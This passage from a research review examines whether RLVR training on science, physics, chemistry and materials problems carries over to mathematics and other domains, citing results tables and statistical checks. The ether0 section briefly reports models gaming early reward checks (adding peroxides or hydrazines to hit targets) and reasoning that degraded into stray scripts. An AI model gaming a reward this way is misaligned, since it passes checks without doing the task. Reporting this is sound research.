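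Training on only the harder problems raised AIME 2024 scores by 5.9 points and lowered HumanEval scores by 9.2, compared with training on the full set. The HumanEval score, which measures how well a model writes short programs, was almost the same as the untrained model's, without the gain of nearly ten points that the easier problems had provided. As training on the harder set continued, Cheng and colleagues saw HumanEval scores collapse after about 100 steps and HiTab scores after about 150.

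This result affects how to read the science row, because Cheng and colleagues filtered the science questions strictly, keeping only those that the stronger model solved at least 50 percentage points more often than the weaker one. The filter may be at least part of the reason HumanEval scores didn't improve after science training at 7 billion parameters. Cheng and colleagues varied difficulty only for mathematics, so there is no run on unfiltered science questions to compare with.

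### Science against logic and puzzles

Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran a similar comparison in *When Domains Interact*, using a newer and smaller model, Qwen3-4B-Base. They took 5,000 problems from each of four domains and sampled eight answers per problem. The logic problems were "knights and knaves" puzzles, in which the solver works out which speakers always lie. The puzzle set had 36 other types of task.

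Their science problems were multiple-choice questions in science, technology, engineering and mathematics. GURU excluded multiple-choice questions to prevent shortcuts, since a model that guesses among four options is rewarded a quarter of the time. Neither set includes laboratory work, such as planning a synthesis or interpreting an instrument's readings. Both studies use "science" to mean written exam questions, which are more like mathematics problems than much of scientists' work is.

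The gains in percentage points from the first step of training to the last were:

| Trained on | MATH500 | GPQA | Logic | Puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 25.7 | 9.0 | 9.0 | 3.8 |
| Science | 20.8 | 27.3 | 3.6 | 2.3 |
| Logic | 24.2 | 13.4 | 76.6 | 3.4 |
| Puzzles | 18.2 | 18.5 | 12.8 | 26.7 |

As in GURU, science training transferred strongly to mathematics but barely to logic or puzzles, where it was the weakest of the four sources. Here, though, science was not an unusually good source for mathematics. Training on puzzles about liars, which teach no algebra, raised MATH500 scores by more than science training did and by almost as much as mathematics training. Most of the improvement therefore probably came from something all four runs shared, such as practice in finishing a solution and stating the answer.

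The GPQA column is harder to interpret, because every run started near 10% on a test where guessing gives 25%. All the scores are also somewhat noisy. The four runs began from the same model, but their first scores on MATH500 ranged from 36.4% to 41.8%, so a gain of two or three points is too small to rely on.

### Mathematics first or science first

Yang and colleagues next trained the model on two domains in succession and tested it at the end. For mathematics and science, the order made a large difference:

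| Training | MATH500 | GPQA |
|---|---|---|
| One domain, tested on that domain | 82.8% | 38.3% |
| Mathematics, then science | 83.3% | 40.8% |
| Science, then mathematics | 77.8% | 25.4% |

(These scores are not comparable with the previous ones, which come from the training logs. There, the model trained only on mathematics finished at 66.3%.)

Both models were trained on the same problems. The model trained on mathematics first was slightly better in each subject than a model trained on that subject alone. The one trained on science first was worse in both, and its GPQA score was no better than guessing.

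Their published settings list only one random seed, but further experiments make it unlikely that this result was an accident of a single run. Yang and colleagues trained the model on mathematics, science and either logic or puzzles, in every possible order, which gives twelve sequences. In the six with mathematics before science, scores ranged from 80.5% to 84.0% on MATH500 and from 35.9% to 39.4% on GPQA. In the six with science before mathematics, they ranged from 77.0% to 79.7% and from 26.3% to 32.4%. Every sequence in the first group therefore scored higher on both tests than every sequence in the second, though some sequences may share their early stages and so may not be independent trials.

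The order of training can matter because both stages adjust the same parameters. While the model trains on mathematics, it receives no reward for science answers, so nothing corrects updates that help mathematics but damage science, and the damage accumulates. Yang and colleagues saw GPQA scores decline gradually in this way during later mathematics training. Later training on logic or puzzles did almost no harm to science, so the damage depends on the second subject as well as on the lack of science training. When a run mixes the subjects, continued rewards for science answers counteract the damage.

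That explains why the subject that came first might suffer, but it doesn't explain why the model that trained on mathematics last was worse at it than the model that trained on it first. The order may also matter because RLVR trains a model on its own answers, so the first stage affects the answers that the second stage learns from. After long training on multiple-choice questions, for instance, a model might settle on an answer early and try fewer approaches to a mathematics problem. This is a guess, as Yang and colleagues offer no mechanism.

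Science training also lowered logic scores, whether it came before or after logic training. The model trained on logic alone scored 88.1% on the logic test, compared with 83.0% when science training came afterwards and 80.5% when it came first. A model trained on mathematics, science and logic together did better than the single-domain models, scoring 95.4% on logic and 40.0% on GPQA. The drop therefore seems to come from training on the subjects one after another, since the same problems did not lower scores when mixed.

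### Science training after supervised fine-tuning

The starting models in both studies had only been through pretraining, so part of every gain may come from learning how to answer. *To Mix or To Merge* (2026) reports an experiment that largely avoids this problem. The researchers began with the same Qwen3-4B-Base but first put it through supervised fine-tuning on 14 million examples, including conversation, mathematics, code and science. They then used GRPO to train separate copies for 400 steps each. The science copy trained on 19,670 problems from the collection that Yang and colleagues had also used. The scores, in per cent, were:

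| Test | After fine-tuning | Then science | Then mathematics | Then instruction-following |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 56.0 | 64.7 | 77.7 | 67.8 |
| AIME 2025 | 51.3 | 56.4 | 70.4 | 60.5 |
| LiveCodeBench (version 5) | 55.9 | 57.7 | 59.6 | 60.8 |
| GPQA Diamond | 42.7 | 53.8 | 58.5 | 49.6 |
| IFEval | 79.5 | 78.9 | 80.6 | 90.9 |
| BFCL (calling software tools) | 50.1 | 49.6 | 50.3 | 50.6 |

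Science training still improved mathematics scores, by 8.7 points on one AIME exam and 5.1 on the other. These gains are better evidence of transfer than the larger ones in GURU, because the model could already solve about half the problems and present the answers before this training. Programming scores rose by less than two points, and scores for instruction-following and tool use fell slightly.

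The other columns weaken the case that science problems have any special value. Mathematics training raised scores on GPQA Diamond, a science test, more than science training did. The researchers suggest that the test depends more on logical reasoning and calculation than on scientific knowledge. Training the model to follow instructions, such as limits on the length or form of an answer, raised scores on both AIME exams and on programming more than science training did. That comparison is fairly even because the two runs took the same number of steps and similar computation (1,141 hours of processor time for science and 1,180 for instruction-following). The mathematics run took 4,782 hours, which may account for some of its lead.

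The researchers found little interference between domains when they either mixed the domains or trained separate copies of the model and merged them afterwards. This is compatible with the order effects, because they never trained a single copy on one subject after another. Yang and colleagues also found that mixing prevents most of the damage.

Every model in these three studies belongs to the Qwen family, and the largest has 32 billion parameters, far fewer than the leading commercial models. In the earlier comparison, mathematics training helped Qwen but did little for Gemma, so the science results could differ just as much in another model family.

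### Guaranteed minimum scores

A generalization bound is a minimum for a model's average accuracy on new problems from a given source, stated at a chosen level of confidence. A bound of 40% at 95% confidence comes from a method that gives a figure above the true accuracy at most one time in twenty. Up to that level of confidence, the bound rules out luck and memorised training problems as explanations for a high test score. It covers the average over many problems, so it does not guarantee that any particular answer is correct.

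Zhu, Alur and Kang (2026), in *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, calculated bounds of this kind that are high enough to be informative ("non-vacuous") for language models with billions of parameters. Many earlier methods give a minimum below what guessing would achieve. For problems from the training domain, the calculation starts with the measured accuracy and subtracts a penalty for possible memorisation, which grows with the amount of information that training added to the model. To keep the penalty small, Zhu and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-4B in the usual way, then taught a second copy to imitate the trained model while allowing only a tiny adjustment to its parameters. The adjustment fits into less than 1,000 bytes, about as much as a long paragraph of text, and the second copy kept 84% to 97% of the first one's performance.

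For another domain, the calculation is simpler. The model has never trained on the new problems, so it can't have memorised them in training, and the penalty for memorisation disappears. With probability at least 1 − δ,

true accuracy ≥ measured accuracy − (1 + √(1/n)) × √(ln(2/δ) / 2m)

where m is the number of test problems and n the number of answers sampled for each. Zhu and colleagues describe evaluations with 4,096 problems and 64 answers to each. At 95% confidence, δ is 0.05 and the deduction comes to about 2.4 percentage points. A cross-domain bound is therefore an ordinary test result with a cautious margin of error taken off.

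They applied this to mathematics, programming, general knowledge and translating questions into database queries, training on each and testing on the other three. In nine of the twelve pairs, the guaranteed minimum was higher than the base model's score. Training on mathematics helped the most. It improved all three other domains, and the guaranteed minimum on general knowledge was 25.9 points above the base model's score. The worst pair was training on database queries and testing on mathematics, where the guaranteed minimum was 4.0 points below the base model's score. The guaranteed minimum already includes a deduction, so a small shortfall like this doesn't necessarily mean that the model got worse.

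The general-knowledge set combines science questions with medicine, law and logic, so the study has no separate science row or column. The large gain from mathematics training on this set is striking because legal questions are far from mathematics. But Zhu and colleagues counted an answer as correct only if it appeared in a box and matched the stored answer exactly, and mathematics training rewards that same presentation. The bound guarantees that the score will hold up on similar questions, but it can't distinguish better reasoning from better presentation.

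Mathematics was also the hardest domain to improve by training on other domains, whereas in GURU and in the experiments by Yang and colleagues it improved with every training domain. The studies used different base models and test problems, so the reason for the difference in results is unclear.

These bounds also can't predict transfer to a domain that nobody has tested. To guarantee a minimum score on legal questions after chemistry training, a developer would still have to collect legal questions with known answers and run the model on them.

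## Models trained on physics problems and tested on mathematics

In GURU, training on science problems raised mathematics scores almost as much as training on mathematics did, but the science problems mixed physics with chemistry and biology. Other groups have trained models on physics alone, and most of those models also improved at mathematics. Physics has the clearest positive results of any science. The transfer is near, since a physics exam question usually becomes algebra once the solver has chosen the right equations.

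### Questions from a physics simulator

Checkable physics problems are much scarcer than checkable mathematics problems. Prabhudesai, Satpathy and colleagues (2026), in *Solving Physics Olympiad via Reinforcement Learning on Physics Simulators*, got round the shortage with Sim2Reason, a program that invents mechanics problems and takes the answers from a simulator. It works as follows:

1. The program picks ready-made parts at random, such as a mass hanging from a pulley, and joins them at fixed connection points. This rules out arrangements such as a prism resting on a block. It varies the quantities that affect the motion, such as masses, and leaves alone those that usually don't, such as the length of a pulley's string.
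2. A simulator called MuJoCo computes how the parts move, and the program records quantities such as velocity, acceleration and string tension. If an acceleration suddenly jumps, perhaps because a block has hit a pulley, the program cuts the recording off at that point.
3. Every part comes with a sentence that describes it. The program strings these sentences together, picks an object, a quantity and a moment, and asks for the value, for example the velocity of block A after 3 seconds. The recording supplies the answer.
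4. The program removes one part of the scene, or glues a joint solid, and runs the simulation again. If the answer stays the same, a model could get it right while ignoring part of the physics, so the program discards the question. About 15% of questions fail this check.
5. The model in training answers the remaining questions and earns a reward when its answer is within 5% of the simulator's.

Prabhudesai and colleagues trained four Qwen2.5 models on about 6,400 of these questions each, and a newer Qwen3 model on half as many. All five could already follow instructions. The training algorithm was GSPO, a relative of GRPO that adjusts each answer as a whole instead of token by token. None of the training questions came from a real exam. The test was a set of 77 mechanics questions from the International Physics Olympiad (IPhO), with these scores in per cent:

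| Model | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 5.7 | 13.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 10.7 | 15.1 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 16.1 | 20.5 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 19.8 | 25.2 |
| Qwen3-30B | 35.6 | 40.0 |

The gains range from a little over 4 points to 7.5, somewhat less than the 5 to 10 points given in the paper's summary. A gain of 4 or 5 points on 77 questions is only three or four questions, but all five models improved, so luck is an unlikely explanation.

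Prabhudesai and colleagues gave Qwen2.5-32B five more tests, two of them in mathematics:

| Test | Before | After | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 (mathematics) | 10.83 | 12.50 | 1.67 |
| MATH500 (mathematics) | 78.4 | 82.8 | 4.4 |
| JEEBench (mechanics questions from an Indian entrance exam) | 34.38 | 52.28 | 17.90 |
| OlympiadBench (mechanics questions) | 41.41 | 44.53 | 3.12 |
| PHYSICS (mechanics questions from textbooks) | 39.42 | 43.09 | 3.67 |

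The AIME gain is too small to provide much evidence of improvement. The model attempted each of the 30 problems eight times, and its correct answers rose from 26 to 30 out of 240. On MATH500, the model solved 22 more of the 500 problems, which is stronger evidence.

Training on mathematics also improved physics scores. When Prabhudesai and colleagues trained the 3-billion-parameter model on 17,000 mathematics problems instead, its IPhO score rose from 5.7% to 10.0%, more than half the gain from simulated physics. So for this model, much of the improvement in olympiad physics didn't require training on physics.

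### The P1 olympiad models

In *P1*, Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2025) collected 5,065 real problems, about four-fifths from physics olympiads and the rest from competition textbooks. A Qwen3 model attempted each problem eight times, and they dropped the ones it never solved or solved more than 70% of the time. For problems with several parts, the reward was the share of parts answered correctly.

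The two trained models have 30 billion and 235 billion parameters. Both started from "thinking" versions of Qwen3, which already write out long reasoning before they answer. On the theory problems of the 2025 International Physics Olympiad (IPhO), the larger model scored 21.2 out of 30, up from 17.1 before training. A gold medal required 19.7. *Perfect score on IPhO 2025 theory by Gemini agent* (2026) reports that a Gemini agent has since received full marks on the same problems.

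Chen and colleagues also ran ten tests outside olympiad physics: six in mathematics, GPQA, Humanity's Last Exam (very hard questions from many fields), LiveCodeBench, and LiveBench (a mix of reasoning, language, data analysis, mathematics and code). The smaller model beat its starting model on all ten. For the larger model, they report gains on four of the mathematics tests, GPQA and Humanity's Last Exam, but not on LiveCodeBench or LiveBench. The evidence that this training helps with code and general questions therefore comes only from the smaller model.

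A successor, P1-VL, can also read diagrams. Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *P1-VL*, trained it on 8,033 physics problems, about two-thirds of them with images. They then gave both generations a test of olympiad-style questions in three sciences, FrontierScience-Olympiad. The scores before and after physics training, in per cent, were:

| Model | Biology | Chemistry | Physics |
|---|---|---|---|
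| P1, 30 billion parameters | 10.0 → 15.0 | 47.8 → 61.9 | 45.3 → 56.3 |
| P1, 235 billion | 26.3 → 22.5 | 58.1 → 67.2 | 57.3 → 65.8 |
| P1-VL, 30 billion | 18.8 → 20.0 | 49.4 → 58.8 | 43.5 → 54.0 |
| P1-VL, 235 billion | 26.3 → 30.0 | 61.9 → 71.3 | 57.8 → 65.5 |

All four models gained at least nine points in chemistry, and three gained more in chemistry than in physics. These gains are hard to explain if the training mainly taught facts about physics. They fit better with an improvement in a skill both subjects need, such as doing long calculations. The biology results are mixed and could easily be noise, because the test had only ten biology questions.

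The larger P1-VL model gained 8.5 points and the smaller gained 7.5 points on AMOBench, a set of mathematics problems at or above the level of the International Mathematical Olympiad. Luo and colleagues describe the improvement as consistent across their tests, which included LiveBench but no programming test.

### Rewards for each stage of a solution

Sim2Reason and P1 reward only final answers. *Axiomatic World Modeling for Physics Reasoning* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) argues that this kind of reward misses a common failure in physics, in which a model misreads the situation and then reasons correctly about the wrong problem. In one of the paper's examples, a model gets the geometry wrong and calculates a negative value for the square of a speed. It then sets the electric field to zero to remove the contradiction, instead of rechecking the geometry.

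Their method, RLAWM, has the model write its solution in two parts and rewards each separately.

In the first part, the model sets up the problem by listing the objects, the conditions, the governing equations and a plan. Another language model extracts short facts from this set-up, such as which law applies to which quantity at which stage, and does the same for a reference set-up. The reward measures the overlap between the two sets of facts with an F1 score, which penalises both invented facts and missing ones. Suppose the model states eight facts, the reference contains ten, and six match. Precision is 6/8, recall is 6/10, and F1 is 2 × 0.75 × 0.6 / (0.75 + 0.6), or about 0.67. RLAWM averages three F1 scores, one for each type of fact.

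In the second part, the model writes its derivation as pseudocode, which a small translation model turns into a working program. A checker then runs about seven tests on it, and the reward is the share that pass. In one training problem, a ball enters a curved track of radius R with v² = gR, where g is the acceleration due to gravity. Gravity and an electric field together do work mgR on it along the track, so its speed at the end must satisfy

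½m(v² − gR) = mgR, which gives v² = 3gR

One attempt listed all the forces correctly but gave an unchanged speed. The checker compares the attempt's change in kinetic energy, which is zero, with mgR, so the attempt fails the test. Another test reruns the attempt's program with a 10% larger radius and checks that the final speed rises by a factor of √1.1, or about 5%.

The set-up and the derivation each count for 40% of the total reward, and the final answer counts for 20%. Partial credit also reduced the share of groups of attempts that gave no training signal, from 29.9% with rewards for final answers only to 9.3% with the checker added.

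Yang and colleagues trained three copies of Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct on 1,080 problems from PhysReason, a collection of physics exam and competition problems, and tested them on the AIME 2026 mathematics competition. The copy trained with RLAWM scored 56.7%. The copy trained with ordinary RLVR scored 46.7%, and the one rewarded by a language model that graded whole solutions against a reference scored 43.3%.

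The RLAWM model's ten-point lead is over a model that was also trained on physics, but with ordinary RLVR. Yang and colleagues list no AIME 2026 score for the model before training, so their result doesn't show that physics training improved its mathematics. Both trained models may have improved, or RLAWM may only have avoided a loss that ordinary RLVR caused. The lead is also just three problems, 17 correct against 14. Even if the RLAWM model solved the same 14 problems as the other model and three more, all three would favor the same model by chance a quarter of the time. Yang and colleagues ran their main physics experiment with three random seeds, and the scores varied by less than two points, but they report only one run for AIME.

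### Formal proofs in physics

A model can also prove theorems in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. The verifier then can't accept a wrong proof, and the model doesn't have to give a boxed final answer. In *PhysProver*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) used GRPO to train DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B, a model that specialises in mathematical proofs, on 5,541 physics statements. About half came from PhysLean, a library of physics written in Lean. The rest began as 29,330 conjectures generated by Claude Sonnet 4.5. Of these, 6,971 were well formed, and at least one of three existing provers could prove 2,608.

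On 250 physics theorems, the share that the model proved at least once in 16 attempts rose from 34.0% to 36.4%. Zhang and colleagues then tested it on MiniF2F, a set of 244 mathematical statements, again with 16 attempts at each:

| Type of problem | Number | Proved before | Proved after |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH (medium difficulty) | 130 | 114 | 118 |
| AMC | 45 | 25 | 25 |
| AIME | 15 | 8 | 7 |
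| International Mathematical Olympiad | 20 | 4 | 4 |
| Other | 34 | 16 | 16 |
| All | 244 | 167 | 170 |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that physics training helps with medium-level mathematics, and that the hardest problems may need skills it doesn't teach. The differences are too small to support either conclusion with confidence. The model gained four theorems on medium problems and lost one out of 15 at AIME level, a loss that could change from one set of attempts to the next. The safer reading is that a model specialized in mathematical proofs learned some physics without losing its mathematical ability.

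Supervised fine-tuning did worse than reinforcement learning. When Zhang and colleagues trained the same prover to imitate proofs written by people and other models, its physics score fell by 6.4 points, while training it to imitate its own correct proofs raised the score by 1.6 points. In Sim2Reason, training Qwen2.5-32B on 200,000 solutions from stronger models also lowered its IPhO score, from 19.8% to 15.9%.

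### What physics and mathematics share

Answer format explained a good part of the gains in earlier experiments, but it probably matters less here, because those experiments mostly started with purely pretrained models. Prabhudesai and colleagues used an instruction-tuned Qwen2.5-32B that started more than 30 points higher on MATH500 than the pretrained version in GURU, so it had much less to gain from better formatting. The P1 models started from versions of Qwen3 that had already been trained extensively to answer such questions.

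Sim2Reason also includes a more direct check, in which Prabhudesai and colleagues trained the 3-billion-parameter model once with the filter that removes questions with shortcuts and once without it. Both runs gave the model the same practice in stating a numerical answer, but its IPhO score rose by 7.5 points with the filter and by only 1.5 without it. Most of the gain therefore depended on what the model had to work out. The check covered only physics, so the gains on MATH500 could have a different source.

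Algebra and multi-step calculation seem the most likely skills to carry over from physics to mathematics. Prabhudesai and colleagues compared solutions from before and after training and found fewer arithmetic slips, better choices of equations and more checking of units and intermediate results. These improvements, except for choosing physical equations, would help directly in a mathematics exam. Chen and colleagues offer a similar explanation for P1, saying that physics problems, like those in neighbouring fields, require symbolic manipulation, deduction over many steps and abstract modelling.

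Training on physics may also raise mathematics scores by teaching models to keep working on hard problems, even if they learn no new algebra. The P1 models' answers grew longer during training, and Chen and colleagues raised the length limit in stages. In the Sim2Reason run on Qwen3-30B, accuracy rose along with answer length. None of these studies separates the effect of longer answers from that of learning new mathematics, for example by letting the original model write answers of comparable length on the mathematics tests.

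These studies also don't show whether training on physics improves mathematics more than training on other subjects would. In *When Domains Interact*, training on puzzles about liars raised MATH500 scores more than training on science problems did. To attribute the gains in mathematics to physics, researchers would need to train the same starting model on an equal number of puzzles or programming problems and run the same tests. Yang and colleagues varied only the reward, and Prabhudesai and colleagues varied the subject but compared the results only on physics.

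### Outside science and mathematics

None of these five studies reports a separate score for law, medicine, planning or conversation. Sim2Reason, RLAWM and PhysProver report results only for physics and mathematics. P1 and P1-VL use a broader range of tests, some of which include subjects far from physics. For example, MMMU, a set of college-level questions with images that Luo and colleagues used, has sections on medicine, business and art. But both papers give only one overall score for each of these tests, so a gain in engineering could hide a loss in medicine.

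Physics training might help in those fields, have no effect or cause harm. Harm is worth checking for because mathematics training made Qwen3-14B-Base worse at following instructions and refusing harmful requests. Luo and colleagues say their model showed little forgetting, but their evidence is a test of reasoning about images in science and mathematics, which wouldn't reveal such losses.

The narrow range of models in these studies also limits the evidence. Apart from the DeepSeek prover, every model with a mathematics result belongs to the Qwen family. Yang and colleagues also trained Gemma-3-12B-IT on physics, and its physics scores improved, but they report AIME results only for Qwen. A mathematics score for Gemma after physics training would have been especially informative, because mathematics training had slightly lowered the same model's scores on most outside tests.

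## Models trained on chemistry and materials problems

Physics is closely related to mathematics, but many chemistry problems involve no algebra. The answer might be a molecule with a given formula, or the main product of a reaction. If training on such problems improved a model's mathematics or programming, that would be stronger evidence of a general gain in reasoning than the same improvement from training on physics. Several groups have trained models on such problems, but few have published the before-and-after scores needed to detect such a gain.

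The best-documented chemistry model is ether0, which FutureHouse, a research organisation in San Francisco, released in 2025.

### ether0's training

Narayanan and colleagues assembled 640,730 problems of 18 types, all with a molecule or a reaction as the answer. In about 75,000, the model has to work out a molecule's structure from its systematic name. In another 61,205, it has to predict what a reaction will produce. In others, it has to propose a molecule with a given formula, a one-step way to make a target from purchasable ingredients (retrosynthesis), or a change that makes a molecule more or less soluble in water. Questions about properties such as smell and toxicity, which make up only 2.5% of the set, are multiple-choice because no program can reliably judge a freely chosen answer.

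Training started from Mistral-Small-24B-Instruct, which has 24 billion parameters, and went through four stages:

1. DeepSeek R1 wrote solutions to some of the problems, and the Mistral model shortened them. SFT on 14,021 of these solutions taught the model to reason first and then answer with a molecule. The developers kept solutions with wrong answers, because R1 solved less than 1% of the problems in many tasks.
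2. They made copies of the model and used GRPO to train each copy on one task or a few related ones. They count seven of these specialists, though their list of settings has eight runs.
3. They collected 186,010 correct solutions from the specialists' training runs and used SFT to train a single model on all of them, together with the examples from the first stage.
4. They used GRPO again to train this model on all the tasks at once. The phase lasted 434 steps, with 768 problems per step and four answers to each, or about 1.3 million answers.

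In almost every case, a response earned a reward only if its answer was correct and it followed a fixed format, with one pair of markers around the reasoning and another around the answer.

Models exploited some early versions of the reward, for example by adding peroxide groups to reach a required number of oxygen atoms, or hydrazines to raise solubility. Narayanan and colleagues therefore added a check that every ring and small cluster of atoms in a proposed molecule also occurs in a known molecule. As accuracy rose, the written reasoning also got worse and began to include invented chemicals and stray characters from other alphabets. When the developers filtered out solutions with Arabic characters, the model began to use Cyrillic ones.

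### What ether0 gained and lost

On reaction prediction, ether0 reached 70% accuracy after 46,000 training examples. The Molecular Transformer, a model built only for this task, scored 64.1% on the same test after training on nearly 480,000 reactions. The comparison somewhat favours ether0, because its training and test reactions came from the same database, while the Molecular Transformer was trained on reactions from patents. But when Narayanan and colleagues retrained the Molecular Transformer on ether0's roughly 60,000 reactions, it never exceeded 30% accuracy, which ether0 passed with a tenth of the data. ether0 probably needed fewer examples because of its general pretraining. If so, this result shows general ability helping with chemistry, not training on chemistry helping with other tasks.

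ether0 also kept some ability to learn from an example in the prompt. On the multiple-choice questions, it scored 50.1%, close to the 52.2% of OpenAI's o1. When each question came with one labelled example, ether0 improved and overtook every general-purpose model in the comparison, while those models mostly stayed level or got slightly worse.

Narayanan and colleagues report that the intensive reinforcement learning also removed the Mistral model's general instruction-following and chat abilities, including multi-turn conversation. They give no scores for these abilities, so the size of the loss is unknown. They do not report any test of mathematics, programming or general knowledge before and after the training.

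The developers of ether0 blame reinforcement learning, but the two SFT stages may also be responsible. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng and colleagues found that SFT on mathematics hurt instruction-following much more than RLVR did, cutting Qwen's IFEval score from 66.2% to 22.0%. But most of ether0's SFT examples came from copies of the same model, which should do less harm than text from another source. The fixed answer format is another likely cause, because in the last phase about 1.3 million answers could earn a reward only by ending in a molecule or a reaction, and none could earn one for good conversation.

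Tests by another group suggest that the damage affects chemistry as well. In *Chem-R*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested ether0 on outside chemistry benchmarks. It scored 65% on reaction prediction, compared with 4% for GPT-4o. But on TOMG-Bench, which tests whether models can follow written instructions to change a molecule, such as by adding or removing a functional group (a cluster of atoms that gives a molecule its typical behaviour), ether0 scored 3% and GPT-4o 32%. ether0 was trained on similar tasks, so the low score was probably due to unfamiliar instructions or answer formats. Without scores for the original Mistral model, we can't tell how much of this weakness came from the chemistry training.

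Other chemistry models are fragile in the same way. *ChemDIRT* (2026), a benchmark that varies question wording and molecular notation, found that many models succeed only within narrow families of tasks and that rewording a question can change their scores sharply. ether0's developers had tried to prevent this by having Gemini 2.5 Flash rephrase three-quarters of the problems in the last phase.

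### Backtracking and verification

If chemistry training does improve reasoning elsewhere, it might do so by strengthening habits that are useful in any subject, such as checking a result or abandoning a line of thought that isn't working. Narayanan and colleagues had a language model, Llama-3.3-70B, count four such habits in ether0's solutions as training went on: backtracking, verification, setting subgoals and working backwards from the goal. They also trained a version of ether0 on the same solutions with the reasoning removed, to see which tasks benefit from reasoning. The results for six of the tasks fall into three patterns:

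| Tasks | Habits during training | Length of solutions | Benefit from reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Molecular formula, functional group | Increased | Increased | Large |
| Systematic names, reaction prediction | Changed little | Increased | Modest |
| Solubility changes, completing a partial molecule | Changed little | Changed little | None clear |

The habits therefore grew only on some tasks. One plausible explanation is that some answers are easier for a model to check than others. To see whether a proposed molecule has the formula C₁₀H₁₂O₂, it can count the atoms and try again if the count is wrong. It has no equally simple way to check the product of a reaction. If this is right, knowing that a model was trained on chemistry tells us little about which habits it has practised, because two sets of chemistry problems can train very different ones. It is unknown whether ether0 also checks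 its work more often outside chemistry.

Chemistry training can even remove these habits. *Distillation, Self-Training, and the Fragility of Learned Chemical Reasoning* (Aneesh, Ibarraran and colleagues, 2026) trained Qwen3-8B to predict reactions in three stages. The model first imitated solutions from a larger model, Kimi K3, then trained on its own correct solutions, and finally learned to prefer its correct solutions to its incorrect ones. Its accuracy rose from 1.2% to 31.0% after the first stage, 38.9% after the second and 42.8% after the third.

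Before training, all of the model's solutions contained a phrase such as "wait" or "let me reconsider". After the first stage, 13% did, close to the 11% in Kimi K3's solutions. The two later stages, in which the model learned from its own work, raised the figure only to 15%. Kimi K3 was given the correct product and asked for concise solutions, so it had little reason to backtrack.

Aneesh and colleagues also tested how the model responds when told its answer is wrong, whether or not it is. The model abandoned between 22% and 32% of its correct answers, depending on the stage of training, compared with 3% to 6% when they only asked it to review its work. It corrected only about 6% of its wrong answers. This criticism lowered accuracy by 3.7 percentage points after the first stage and by 9.2 after the last. The model had become much better at predicting reactions but not at judging its own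 predictions. This experiment didn't use GRPO, so the result may not carry over to RLVR.

### Substitutions in crystals

*MAT-PREF* (Leung, Kim and Park, 2026) reports a smaller experiment on inorganic materials, with tests that resemble the training problems to varying degrees. In each multiple-choice question, the model chooses which element to substitute at one position in a crystal to achieve a given goal. For instance, one question is whether barium, calcium, lead or cadmium should replace strontium in SrTiO₃ to give the most negative formation energy, a measure of stability. The answer, calcium, comes from quantum-mechanical calculations in a public database.

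They trained Qwen3-8B by SFT on 7,130 solutions from DeepSeek R1, then by GRPO for 113 steps. The original model had scored only 1.1% on new materials from familiar crystal families, mostly because it ran out of space before answering. The model after SFT is therefore the better baseline. They repeated the training on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Accuracy, in per cent, was:

| Test questions | Qwen after SFT | Qwen after GRPO | Llama after SFT | Llama after GRPO |
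|---|---|---|---|---|
| New materials from familiar crystal families | 44.9 | 65.2 | 49.4 | 70.8 |
| Materials from three unfamiliar families | 47.9 | 71.6 | 57.8 | 73.4 |
| Familiar materials, different property | 50.2 | 60.0 | 55.3 | 60.0 |

For the materials in the last row, the models were trained only on formation energy and tested on the band gap, which determines how well a material conducts electricity. GRPO improved both models on all three sets, and Llama's gains matter because most evidence on transfer comes from Qwen. The gains were smallest when the tested property differed from the trained one. All three sets use the same type of question, though, so this is near transfer.

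Leung and colleagues then tested both models on 42 chemistry questions from a subset of Humanity's Last Exam that FutureHouse had checked for errors. On the 15 multiple-choice questions, the trained Qwen model got 5 right and the original model got 2. On the 27 questions that needed an exact answer, the trained model got 1 right and the original got none.

Fisher's exact test gives the probability that a difference this large would arise by chance. Between them, the two models gave 30 multiple-choice answers, and 7 were correct. If training made no difference, those 7 could have fallen anywhere among the 30. The probability that exactly k of them belong to the trained model is

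C(15, k) × C(15, 7 − k) / C(30, 7)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. For the trained model to do at least as well as it did, k must be 5, 6 or 7:

- k = 5: 3,003 × 105 / 2,035,800 ≈ 0.155
- k = 6: 5,005 × 15 / 2,035,800 ≈ 0.037
- k = 7: 6,435 × 1 / 2,035,800 ≈ 0.003

The sum is about 0.195. An equally large difference in favour of the original model is just as likely, so the two-sided p-value is about 0.39. If the training had no effect, a gap of three or more questions in either direction would appear about 39% of the time. Researchers usually look for a p-value below 0.05. Including the other 27 questions lowers the p-value only to 0.26.

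Fisher's test treats the two sets of answers as independent, but both models answered the same questions. Comparing them question by question would give a p-value of at least 0.25, as with the RLAWM model's three-problem lead on AIME. With the same percentages, Fisher's test would need about three times as many questions, 15 of 45 against 6 of 45, to give a value just below 0.05.

The trained model's shorter answers may also explain part of the gap. Responses were limited to 4,096 tokens, and the original model often failed to finish within that limit. On one question that both models answered correctly, the original wrote 2,469 words and the trained model wrote 486. On another, the trained model was just as brief but chose the wrong option. Leung and colleagues say the sample is too small to tell whether the trained model is better at chemistry or only more decisive.

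They also ran three existing tests before and after the GRPO stage, which few developers of chemistry models do. The score on ARC-Challenge, a set of 1,172 school science questions, rose from 90.6% to 91.2%. High-school chemistry rose from 84.7% to 86.2%, and college chemistry fell from 62.0% to 59.0%, a loss of three questions out of 100. They conclude that the training preserved general reasoning. The scores suggest that GRPO left school science intact, but all three tests are multiple-choice science exams, much like the training questions, and none covers conversation, instruction-following, programming or mathematics. The comparison also starts after SFT, so it can't show any harm from that stage.

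The amount of training may help explain why ether0 lost so much while this model seems to have lost little. This model trained for 113 steps, with 64 questions per step and eight answers to each question, or about 58,000 answers in total. That is less than a twentieth of the number in ether0's last phase alone.

### Chem-R and the missing scores

Chem-R was trained from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct in three stages: SFT on chemical notation and facts, training to imitate structured solutions from a larger Llama model, and GRPO on nine types of chemistry task, with more practice on its weaker ones. The last stage raised its accuracy on reaction prediction from 69% to 82% and on retrosynthesis from 28% to 39%.

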